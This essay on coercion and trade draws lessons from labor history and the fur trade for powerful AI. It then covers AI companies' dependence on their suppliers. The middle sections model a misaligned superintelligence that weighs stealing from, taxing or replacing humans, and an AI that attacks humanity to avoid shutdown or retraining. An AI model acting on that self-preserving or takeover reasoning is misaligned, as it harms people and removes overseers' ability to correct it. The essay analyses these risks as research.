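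$$a = \eta\,\chi'(g)$$

Here χ′(*g*) is how fast the cost of coercion rises as the employer uses more of it, and η measures how expensive coercion is overall. If η is 1 and coercion costs *g*²/2, the best *g* equals *a*. The employer then uses 0.8 units of coercion if they want the work to succeed 80 percent of the time, and 0.5 units if they want it to succeed 50 percent of the time.

In the model, employers use less coercion on workers who have better outside options. Such workers are expensive to keep, so employers settle for less effort, and coercion then saves less in wages. When a worker's product becomes more valuable, employers want more effort and use more coercion, which can leave the worker worse off.

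Labor scarcity raises the price of what workers produce, which encourages coercion, as Domar thought, but it also raises wages outside the coercive sector, which discourages coercion. Coercion grows only if the price effect is larger. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this is why serfdom spread in Eastern Europe as populations fell, since the rise in crop prices there probably outweighed the improvement in peasants' opportunities elsewhere.

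A worker's outside option also depends on how other employers behave, because in the model someone who escapes may end up with another coercive employer. If the chance of that is 50 percent, each unit of average coercion by employers lowers the outside option by one unit. If the chance is 90 percent, each unit lowers it by nine. Employers can also reduce the outside option directly. Dippel, Greif and Trefler's *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* models plantation owners who lobby the government to evict and jail small farmers living on land they do not own, so that fewer people can live without plantation work. The paper applies this model to 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies after slavery ended in 1838.

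On this account, the trappers around Hudson Bay were hard to coerce because they had guns, were spread over a huge area, and could feed themselves without the Company.

### Peace from profit or from weakness

The Company may have behaved well more because it was weak than because trade was profitable. Its employees lived in a few posts at the edge of a territory they did not control, thousands of kilometers from home. Carlos and Lewis write that neither side could coerce the other. An AI system that traded peacefully with people while they could still switch it off would be in a similar position, and people could learn little from its behavior about what it would do once they could no longer switch it off.

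If Europeans kept the peace only because they were weak, we would expect them to have turned to force as they grew stronger, whatever they were trying to get. If they kept the peace because they gained from trade, we would expect them to have continued paying for furs even when they were strong, and to have used force mainly to take things that did not require Native people's work, such as land.

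The American record of treaties and battles fits the first explanation, but settlers' demand for land grew at the same time as the army, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right. Wood's work on treaty prices is better evidence. Even when the government bought land by treaty instead of taking it by force, its military strength lowered the price.

Events around Hudson Bay give more support to the explanation that Europeans traded because they gained from it. The company there searched for better tobacco, which it had no need to do if it only wanted to avoid a fight. Europeans could also send forces to the bay. The French captured Fort Albany and another English post in 1686, but the forts gave them only a place to trade, and they still depended on trappers for furs. In the late nineteenth century, under the same Canadian government, Native people on good farmland had to make way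 for settlers, while those in the northern forests could go on selling furs.

But the profits of the fur trade did not protect hunters everywhere. In the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, Russian traders in the eighteenth century took hostages from Aleut villages to make the men hunt sea otters. The Russians needed the hunters' skill just as much as the English did, but they could force the Aleuts to hunt because armed ships could reach their coastal villages. The Company's trappers were safer because their buyer both needed them and could not easily control them.

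### Why people do not trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humanity sometimes say that humans do not trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) argued that the reason humans don't would not apply to AI.

Ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or carrying glue into tiny cracks. Grace estimated the cost of hiring them to sweep a cafeteria, a job where they have less of an advantage over people. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 if they accepted sugar. She raised this to $5, since they might need better pay to give up foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a small animal's carcass in a few weeks, which she estimated at about 70 grams a day. The floor of a small cafeteria probably collects less than 50 grams of crumbs,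 so the colony could clean it for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

Grace's estimate is rough, but ants would be worth hiring even if they cost much more. She thinks nobody hires them because people cannot tell them what to do or explain that they will be paid. They may also lack the memory to keep a promise. Even a very simple message would help both sides. People could offer the ants in a kitchen a plate of honey in the garden if they left, instead of killing them. AI systems can already talk to people, so they would not face this obstacle.

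Communication makes trade possible, but the stronger side may still choose not to trade. English traders and Cree trappers began without a common language, yet they traded for two centuries. The governments that took Native land could also talk to its owners, and they negotiated treaties with them. People can give orders to horses and dogs too, but they own these animals rather than hire them.

Grace conceded a more important difference between ants and people, which is that ants can do many things humans can't, while AI systems will probably one day do everything humans do. She did not think this had to happen as soon as AI became very powerful, so people might keep a range of small jobs for a while. She added that even someone with no useful skills can sometimes offer to move out of the way. Native nations often did this when they sold their land, and the price they got depended on what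 it would have cost to drive them off.

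## Models of a powerful AI that can trade or steal

The United States paid less for Native land once it could easily have taken the land by force. A superintelligence might similarly choose between buying what people own and taking it. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, modeled that choice in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). His AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its designers did not intend. It gives no weight to human welfare and aims, for example, to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc that people own.

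Thompson argues that even this AI would often have selfish reasons to leave people something. He starts with a case where people can still punish theft, then removes their protections one at a time.

### When people can punish theft or leave

In the first version, the AI either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, a government can take the zinc back and punish the AI, perhaps by cutting off its internet access or capping its electricity. The AI would most like to steal the zinc without being punished, but it would rather buy it than be punished for stealing.

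The AI therefore has to judge whether people would carry out the threat. Suppose, with invented figures, that people lose 50 if they let a theft pass and 20 if they punish it. They will punish it, and the AI knows this, so it buys its zinc. If punishing the theft would instead lose them 80, they do better to accept it, so the AI steals. Thompson adds that people might sensibly put up with some theft by AIs, as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. His version has only one encounter, and a government that expected many more might punish a theft at a loss to make its later threats believable.

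Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals in neighboring areas. People can respond to theft by moving some of their zinc production to the area of a rival that takes less. To keep that production, the local AI may take only part of the zinc. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft". The rival gives people a better alternative, but no AI in this market pays for zinc, so people only choose which one takes a share of it.

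This protection depends on how much people can take with them when they leave. A miner can't take the mine, so an AI whose main goal is to get the mine may be better off if the miner leaves.

### A monopolist that taxes

If people have nowhere else to go, because one AI is far stronger than the others or because the AIs have agreed not to compete, Thompson thinks the AI would still limit what it takes. This is because it has, in effect, a property right in everything people will ever make, and taking too much now would reduce the value of that right. He borrowed the idea from the economist Mancur Olson's work on dictators, and he calls the AI's regular share a tax, although people get nothing in return for it.

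Let *S* be what the AI gains by taking everything once, and *T* what it collects each period by taxing. After a theft, people have little reason to produce much, so the AI can take only a smaller amount, *s*, in each later period. The last term, δ, is the weight the AI gives to the next period compared with the present one. It lies between 0 and 1, and is higher for a more patient AI. The AI taxes if

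$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \geq S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}$$

The left side is the value of taxing forever, and the right side is the value of stealing everything now and then taking what little people go on to make. The condition simplifies to

$$\delta(S - s) \geq S - T$$

If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 5, the AI taxes only if δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. When δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 300 to the AI and stealing is worth 145, so it taxes. When δ is 0.5, it steals, because taxing is worth only 60 and stealing is worth 105.

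Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan. But δ also depends on what the AI could earn by investing what it stole, so the danger of theft would be greatest when the AI economy was growing fastest. If the AI could double its resources every period, a unit in the next period would be worth at most half a unit now. Its δ would then be at most 0.5, and it would steal even if it expected to exist forever.

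In this model, the monopolist AI never trades, however patient it is, because buying zinc costs it something and taxing does not. People are productive enough to be worth keeping, but not strong enough to make the AI pay them.

The model also does not establish how well people would live. Thompson assumes only that the tax leaves them enough reason to keep producing. He applies the same logic to slavery, arguing that a patient owner would provide food, education and healthcare if these raised output. He sees this as protection against gratuitous cruelty, but it would not prevent profitable cruelty, and employers have often found coercion profitable.

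Thompson also suggests that the AI might limit its own power, as rulers have sometimes done to encourage investment. It could promise a fixed tax rate, for example, or a cap on its share. If people believed the promise, they might produce enough extra that the AI ended up with more. But nobody could force this AI to keep its promise, so people would have reason to trust it only as long as it gained more by keeping the promise than by breaking it.

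### Payment in advance

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take from people and no stake in what those people produce later. This could happen if many AIs had weak claims to the same zinc, because each would expect another to take whatever it left behind.

A large stock of zinc would now invite theft, so people make only enough for themselves and offer to make more if the AI pays first. The AI cannot steal zinc that has not been made, so it can pay in advance, steal the little that people have, or ignore them. Thompson adapted this scenario from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.

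Let *E* be what the AI gains from a completed trade, *I* what it gains by ignoring people and using its time elsewhere, and β the weight it gives to a delivery that comes later. Thompson assumes that *I* is greater than the gain from stealing next to nothing. The AI therefore pays in advance if

$$\beta \geq \frac{I}{E}$$

If *E* is 20 and *I* is 15, for example, β must be at least 0.75. Each person has a reason not to make zinc that the AI would steal, so people do not need to organize a strike to get this result.

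When the AI pays in advance, people here receive the full gain from trade, their best result in the paper. They are worse off than under the monopolist only if the AI is too impatient to pay and leaves them at subsistence, so it is odd that Thompson describes them as worse off.

The good result depends on two of the model's simplifications. The game ends when people deliver the zinc, so the AI cannot take back what it paid. The AI also cannot force people to work, the way Russian fur traders forced the Aleuts to.

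### When machines can replace people

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI cares little about the future. But in his model of the monopolist, the AI's patience protects people only because stealing now would leave it less to take later.

The following extension, which is not in Thompson's paper, tests that assumption. Suppose that after the theft the AI puts machines on the land people were using, and that these yield *R* each period after all running costs. *R* then replaces *s*, and the AI taxes only if

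$$\delta(S - R) \geq S - T$$

With *S* at 100 and *T* at 30, the AI needs more patience to keep taxing as the machines improve.

| What the machines yield each period (*R*) | Lowest δ at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 28 | 0.97 |
| 40 | None |

At an *R* of 40, the AI would tax rather than steal only if δ were at least 70/60, or about 1.17, but δ is always below 1. The AI therefore steals however patient it is, as it does whenever *R* is at least as large as *T*. At this *R*, stealing's advantage over taxing grows with patience. Taxing is worth 300 and stealing 460 when δ is 0.9, compared with 3,000 and 4,060 when δ is 0.99.

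The cost of building the machines might deter a less patient AI. If they cost 200, an AI with a δ of 0.9 would value theft at 260 and keep taxing. At 0.99, it would value theft at 3,860 and steal.

The AI has to choose between the machines and the tax only if people are in the way. If the machines worked just as well in an empty desert, the AI could collect both *R* and *T*. People are in most danger when they occupy land or use energy that the machines need, as Native nations were when settlers wanted their land for farms.

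People might also survive by paying a higher tax. Suppose they make 60 units each period and can live on 15. At a tax of 30, they keep 30. If machines could yield 40 on the same land, people could still offer up to 45, provided they worked just as hard at the higher rate. An AI with a δ of at least 0.92 would accept 45 and let them stay, but they would keep only 15, half of what they had before. Better machines can therefore make people much poorer well before the AI would gain from getting rid of them.

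Being able to replace people with machines weakens the other protections too. A threat to leave has little effect on an AI that can put machines on the empty land, and rivals with the same machines would have little use for the refugees. When people ask for payment in advance, the AI can ignore them instead. If it can gain 20 by making the zinc itself, as much as it would gain from the trade, it will not pay in advance at any β below 1.

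Thompson expects comparative advantage to keep people useful, since the AI might have better uses for its processing power than making zinc, such as designing spacecraft or tiny machines. In the extension, giving up that work lowers *R*, but by less as the AI builds more compute and completes its most valuable projects.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might harm people by accident, for example through pollution. People could then pay it to stop. If the pollution cost people 1,000 and the AI could clean it up for 10, any payment in between would leave both better off. He argues that greater harm would give people more reason to find a way to pay.

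An AI that needs nothing is very hard to bribe. However much people would give up to stop the pollution, they must own something worth at least 10 to the AI that it cannot take for less than the cost of cleaning up. An AI that did not need human labor might still want human land, which would give it a reason to steal.

### Giving AIs something to lose

People did well in Thompson's first case because they could punish the AI. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein doubt that punishment would work under current law. They point out that AI systems are property, so a company can delete or retrain one whose goals it dislikes. An AI that already expects this has nothing more to lose, so a fine or a prison term would not deter it.

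They focus mainly on AIs of what they call moderate power, which have some chance of escaping human control but would risk a great deal in a fight. They model the choices of one such AI and of humanity as a game with these payoffs.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

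A human attack includes shutting down or retraining the AI, and an AI attack means disempowering or destroying humanity. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do people. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back.

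The numbers are invented, but this result depends only on their order. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the real game might be different, for example one in which each side prefers peace as long as the other keeps it. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

A law against deleting AIs would give an AI reason to obey people only under some payoffs. Salib and Goldstein suppose that under such a law an obedient AI would get 1,500 and the people exploiting its work would get 3,500. The AI would then do better by obeying than by rebelling. But if a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the law could not work. The AI would need at least 1,000 to obey, and people would need at least 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, but there would be only 3,999 to divide. The AI would also have reason to doubt that people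 would keep a law that cost them money.

### Many small contracts

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights, although they are not human and pursue their own goals. (Salib discussed the proposal before publication in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). The same podcast later interviewed Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, about a related idea in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026).)

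A contract not to go to war would be useless, since the winner would leave no court to sue in. But courts could enforce a small contract, such as one for an AI to design a vaccine in return for some computing power. Without a court, each side would want to take what the other had delivered and give nothing back, but a court makes a party that breaks the contract pay damages and legal costs. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side then gets a payoff of 3 if both perform and 2 if only one does, so both perform.

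The AI needs property rights because its owner or the government could otherwise confiscate whatever it earned. It needs the right to sue because anyone free to destroy it could turn any offer into a threat. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities, since these could quickly upset the balance. They take no firm position on political rights.

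Each side gains 3 from a trade, while a successful attack gains the attacker 5,000. But an attack can succeed only once, and the two sides can keep trading. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, which makes peace the better choice.

This calculation gives gains in the distant future the same weight as gains today. Salib and Goldstein write that accounting for impatience would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that is true only if the AI is extremely patient. If each trade counts for 99 percent as much as the one before it, even an endless series is worth only 300. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, each trade must count for more than 99.94 percent as much as the one before it. That might be realistic if the AI traded thousands of times a day, but not if it traded once a month.

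The model also fixes the value of a successful attack at 5,000, but an AI that could replace people would keep earning after it had got rid of them, as in Thompson's case. If its machines yielded 2 per round and trade would have yielded 3, trade would take more than 5,000 rounds to become the better choice. If the machines yielded 3 or more, trade would never become the better choice. Salib and Goldstein do not model this extension either, but they reach a similar conclusion, accepting that rights will do little good if human comparative advantage runs out.

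### Why human labor still matters

Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore depends on people having something to sell for a long time. Trade in resources alone would end once each resource had gone to whoever valued it most, but people can sell their labor again every day.

They expect people to remain better than AI at a few tasks for longer than many assume, perhaps because some training data is hard to get or because robots lack sensitive hands. For the period after that, they rely on comparative advantage, citing Noah Smith. In their example, an AI cares only about finding prime numbers and is better than people at everything, including maintaining its own computers. It might still hire people to do the maintenance, paying them in vaccine formulas, to save its computing power for the search.

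Like Noah Smith, they accept that this works only if people do not use up the resource the AI is shortest of. They write that if that resource were energy, the AI would want to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a very capable AI might solve this by inventing fusion power. It would then be limited by chips instead, although it could use the extra energy to make more of them.

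They cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries have less religious violence, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Most research on war also finds that countries that depend on each other economically fight less often. In these cases, neither side could have replaced the other with machines, so the evidence applies to AI only while people remain hard to replace.

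### Why both sides have to expect peace

Even when long-run trade is worth more than 5,000, war is still possible. An AI that expects people to attack gets 1,000 by attacking first and nothing by trying to trade. People are in the same position. Each side wants peace only if it thinks the other probably does too, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt.

The more valuable trade is, the less sure the AI has to be that people will trade too. If peace is worth 10,000 to the AI, it should trade if it sees more than about a one in six chance that people will do the same. If peace is worth 5,100, it needs to be more than 90 percent sure.

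Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant rights early, while AIs are still weak. People could make a weak AI work for nothing, so letting it keep part of its earnings would be a costly way to show that they mean to trade. Salib and Goldstein think people could take the rights back after an AI did something terrible. But if people can easily take rights back, an early grant gives an AI less reason to trust them.

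### Whether AIs would end up owning everything

AIs that can earn and own property might use their wealth to become strong enough to do without people. Salib and Goldstein answer this objection by arguing that whether an AI would go to war depends less on whether it could win than on whether victory would be worth more than continued trade. Suppose that war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer to keep the peace and divide the 20 percent that war would destroy.

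As the AI gets stronger, the terms get worse for people. If it had a 95 percent chance of winning the same war, it could expect 76 percent of all resources and people could expect 4 percent. Any peace that left people with between 4 and 24 percent would still be better for both sides than war. An AI could therefore take most of what people own just by threatening war.

Salib and Goldstein also argue that AI rights are unlikely to make war more probable, because war is already almost certain without them in their model. They think their proposal could backfire mainly by delaying a war until an AI had become too powerful to lose, which would make the war worse. For this to happen, a moderately powerful AI would have to use its rights to become so strong that it could win with almost no losses and had no use for human work.

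This defense depends on the assumption that war is otherwise almost certain. If people could control most AIs without granting them rights, granting those rights might create a new danger. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI weak enough to control would not become a threat merely by owning things. An AI that could become one, they argue, could also get resources by persuading people to help it or by copying itself across the internet, so it was never really under control. That argument seems too hasty to me, because an AI that has to steal computing power risks discovery at every step, while one with a bank account can buy it openly.

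They would attach duties to the rights. AIs would need human oversight to improve their own abilities, could not buy weapons or invest in political influence, and would have to report how they used their computing power. Because a violation might do no immediate harm, penalties would depend on how much it helped the AI gain power. An AI with property would have something to lose by breaking these rules, but the rules would protect people only while courts and regulators could enforce them.

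Salib and Goldstein therefore also want people to invest in ways to make an attack riskier or more harmful for the AIs themselves. An off switch that worked only some of the time would still make an AI hesitate. A system that wrecked the production of advanced AI chips if AIs attacked would do the same, and it might hurt AIs far more than people. Governments could even ban AIs from getting better at tasks that people still do best. That would keep people useful, but they would give up the cheaper goods that better AIs could have made.

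These measures are meant mainly to prevent a violent takeover, but AIs could also acquire nearly everything legally. Suppose they start with 1 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 20 percent a year while human wealth grows by 3 percent. AIs would own about half of everything after 30 years and 99 percent after 60. By then, people would be almost six times as rich as at the start, and every trade could have benefited both sides.

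A government could slow this by taxing AIs. Salib and Goldstein expect governments to keep these taxes moderate, as they usually do with foreign companies, because very high taxes would destroy the gains from trade. The duties Salib and Goldstein propose do not limit how much land or how many companies AIs may own.

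## AI companies, their suppliers and their customers

AI systems can't own property today, so any economic power they bring goes to the companies that control them. By late 2026 the leading AI laboratories were selling models that could do a very wide range of work. If having general-purpose AI freed a company from relying on others, these laboratories should be among the first to benefit. In 2026 Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had to disclose more about whom they rely on when each filed an S-1, the prospectus that a company publishes before it first sells shares on an American stock exchange.

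### What a frontier model depends on

Frontier models run on chips made by a long chain of industries, most of which have very few firms. The chain starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. ASML shipped its first prototypes of these machines in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with them around 2019. A new rival might go faster because it would know the method works, but it would have to match ASML's suppliers, such as Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors.

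TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make chips that other companies design. It had about 70 percent of the contract chipmaking market in 2025 and a larger share of the most advanced chips. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there more than four years later, although it already knew how to make the chips. AI chips also need very fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

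AI labs have more choice among chip designers. Nvidia is the largest, but Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) reports that Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million chips and well over one gigawatt of capacity, about what a large nuclear reactor produces. According to the investor site InterCapital, later deals provide up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's chips and about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's, with Broadcom supplying the Google chips between 2027 and 2031.

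Anthropic uses three kinds of chip, so it can bargain with each designer. But TSMC makes the main processors for all three, so switching from Nvidia's chips to Google's would give Anthropic little protection if TSMC's factories stopped. A customer that counts only its direct suppliers can easily overestimate how many alternatives it has.

Data centers are quicker to build than chip factories. xAI says it built its first Colossus data center, in a disused factory in Memphis, in 122 days, an exceptionally short time. It brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for the electricity grid to supply all the power. Inc. Russia reports that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April 2026, alleging that the company was running 46 turbines with permits for only 15. xAI argued that turbines on trailers needed no permit under state law, but the federal environmental agency disagreed.

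SpaceX plans to spend another $2.8 billion on turbines over three years. The company acknowledges in its prospectus that a court order against the turbines or the loss of permits could harm its AI business. A Tennessee court could therefore stop work that competing laboratories could not, even if AI became better at writing software.

### Attempts to do without suppliers

A firm integrates vertically when it takes over work its suppliers or customers used to do. Google has done this more than any other company with a leading model. It designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centers, trains its Gemini models and sells them through products that billions of people already use. It still relies on Broadcom to help turn its designs into chips and on TSMC to make them.

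OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would design chips too, and that it and Broadcom would develop and deploy 10 gigawatts of them by the end of 2029. This gives OpenAI an alternative to Nvidia, but also a new supplier that it can't easily replace. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, told Tesla's shareholders in November 2025 that the company would probably have to build a giant chip factory because existing suppliers could not make enough chips. Such a factory would make Tesla less dependent on TSMC, but Tesla would presumably have to buy the lithography machines from ASML.

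General AI did not make any of these companies more self-sufficient. Google was designing AI chips and running huge data centers years before it had a model that could do many kinds of work, and money and engineering experience seem to explain its position much better than general AI does. AI may eventually help a newcomer design chips faster, but the newcomer would still have to wait for a factory with the capacity to make them.

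Anthropic hopes to get further ahead by using AI to improve AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus to mean that this is the core of the company's business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. UberTool, the imaginary firm in the 2008 debate, had a similar plan and meant to buy little from others while carrying it out, whereas Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, by Mowshowitz's count, and he thinks it will need more.

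### Renting from a rival

Some of that compute comes from a direct competitor. In May 2026 SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use its Colossus data centers. According to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?*, SpaceX had built the data centers for xAI, whose Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude. Three months before the disclosure, Musk had called Anthropic a threat to Western civilization.

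Opportunity cost explains much of this. According to its prospectus, SpaceX had enough capacity for both its own models and its customers, and analysts cited by Inc. Russia estimated that Grok had been losing popularity. SpaceX therefore gave up little by renting out chips that would otherwise have sat idle, while Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. Portugal and England traded wine for cloth for the same reason, but Anthropic could use the capacity it rented to take customers from SpaceX.

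The arrangement soon grew, and by October the two companies had signed and amended several contracts worth up to $120.5 billion, according to Anthropic's prospectus as described in the Russian report *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска будет обслуживать Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which it expects by December 2026.

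Anthropic's payments to SpaceX would come to $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly twice SpaceX's entire revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. They would also equal more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which Mowshowitz gives as $16.8 billion. Each company would be in serious trouble if the other withdrew, and either can do so with 90 days' notice after the first fixed periods end in January and March 2027.

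Who would suffer more depends on how scarce compute is. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that an emergency move to other data centers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. It based that estimate on a contract price of $1.25 billion a month, so the cost is probably higher now. Even xAI's record construction time was longer than the notice period. As long as other laboratories are also looking for chips, SpaceX could find a new tenant quickly. If there were too many data centers, Anthropic could move easily, and SpaceX would be left with empty buildings and much less revenue.

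Google and Amazon are suppliers to Anthropic that also invest in it and resell its models. By October 2025, Google had invested about $3 billion in the company and Amazon $8 billion. Google therefore earns something when a customer leaves Gemini for Claude, both as a shareholder and by renting chips to Anthropic. This gives Google a reason to keep supplying a competitor. It also means that a market with several leading laboratories may spread profits less widely than the number of laboratories suggests.

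Customers are less tied to Anthropic than Anthropic is to its suppliers. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that since late 2025 the company has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026. Including contracts that are cancellable or only planned could nearly double the total, which probably explains Mowshowitz's higher figure. Anthropic owes the $417 billion whether or not business is good, but its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

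These links could spread losses as well as profits. According to Yeni Şafak, the International Monetary Fund fears that if AI earned less than investors expect, share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay, and companies would not receive the revenue they had promised one another. OpenAI has similar ties to several suppliers, including a five-year, $300 billion agreement with Oracle. Mutual dependence gives these companies little protection from a mistake they all make, although it protects each of them from the others.

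### Who goes without when compute is short

Noah Smith's argument about jobs depends on compute being scarce enough that AI companies have to choose how to use it. They have had to do so for several years. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had run out of graphics chips and would delay its new GPT-4.5 model for customers on the $20-a-month plan. A month later so many people were making pictures with ChatGPT that OpenAI temporarily limited how many each could request.

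Anthropic also rationed its customers' use of Claude. They often hit a limit partway through a job, and Anthropic lowered the limits at busy times. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports that after renting Colossus, Anthropic doubled the amount of work that paying customers could give its coding tool, Claude Code, in any five hours. The company also stopped lowering the limits at busy times and let businesses send many more requests to its Opus models.

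An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* listed Anthropic's options if new data centers are late. It can limit usage, make new customers wait, or buy compute elsewhere, probably at a higher price. It can also take chips its researchers need to train the next model and use them to serve customers. That last option may be the easiest to hide and the most expensive in the long run, because newer models bring in most of the revenue.

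While compute was short, some of Claude's users moved their work to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, because another company's AI was the best substitute. Noah Smith could reply that not all AI companies were short of compute at the same time, or that people did some of the work themselves. Still, a shortage at one company gives human workers much less bargaining power than an industry-wide shortage would, because employers can try other AI companies first.

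Scarcity also lets a laboratory choose among its customers. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to keep it for long-term customers. The purchase fell through a few weeks later, and Windsurf's leaders left for Google.

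### Laboratories that compete with their customers

Even before Anthropic cut Windsurf off, it had begun competing with Windsurf by selling Claude Code, which did much the same job. Every company that builds its product on a laboratory's model runs the risk that its supplier will become a competitor.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory spends $10 a month to run a model for one programmer and charges a toolmaker $20 for it. The toolmaker spends another $3 on its own software, so it loses money at any price below $23. If the laboratory sells a similar tool for $22 and also spends $3 on software, it makes $9 on each customer, slightly less than the $10 it made as a supplier. But it now sells to those customers directly, and it can raise the price after the toolmaker has gone.

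Investors take this risk seriously. In early February 2026, Anthropic released tools that let Claude review contracts and do other legal work. Shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell legal information and software, each fell by more than a tenth in one day. Thomson Reuters had used AI laboratories' models to build its own legal assistant. Investors were anticipating lost sales that had not yet occurred. Both companies own large legal databases that a laboratory can't copy just by training a better model.

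A toolmaker can protect itself by offering models from several laboratories, so that its users lose little if one laboratory withdraws. Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI, did this.

### The Cursor case

OpenAI had supplied models to Cursor for nearly four years when SpaceX became interested in buying Cursor. In April 2026, Cursor and SpaceX announced a partnership combining Cursor's product with SpaceX's compute. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*, SpaceX could buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay it a $10 billion fee. In June, SpaceX chose to buy Cursor, and it completed the purchase on August 14.

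OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. On August 28 it told SpaceX that it intended to cancel and proposed November 12 as the last day, the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then Cursor would keep the models it had but get no new ones, including the forthcoming Astra. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk's takeover, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's rules.

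The admission concerned distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Musk said xAI had done this with OpenAI's models. Cursor sends many programming problems to OpenAI and gets solutions back, so its new owner could have used those solutions to train its own models. OpenAI's stated reason was therefore plausible, though it sells Codex and may also have been glad to weaken a rival's newly acquired coding tool.

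Cursor had other suppliers. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI accounted for about 5 percent of traffic, according to most reports, or of customers, according to Engadget. A share of traffic could understate OpenAI's importance to Cursor, because a programmer who uses OpenAI's model only for the hardest problems adds little traffic but might switch tools to keep it. Claude already handled much more of Cursor's work, and Anthropic promised to increase the compute for it.

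Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* explains that users could also have bought access directly from OpenAI and connected it to Cursor. They would have paid separately for each use, and several Cursor features, including automatic code completion, would not have worked with it. OpenAI also recommended installing its own Codex inside Cursor. Cursor would then still have supplied the editor, but OpenAI would have gained a direct relationship with those users.

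OpenAI extended Cursor's access past November 12 without setting a new cutoff date. At the end of the month, SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build. On December 2, OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement. Grok Build now offers OpenAI's entire GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and credited technical progress by both teams. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

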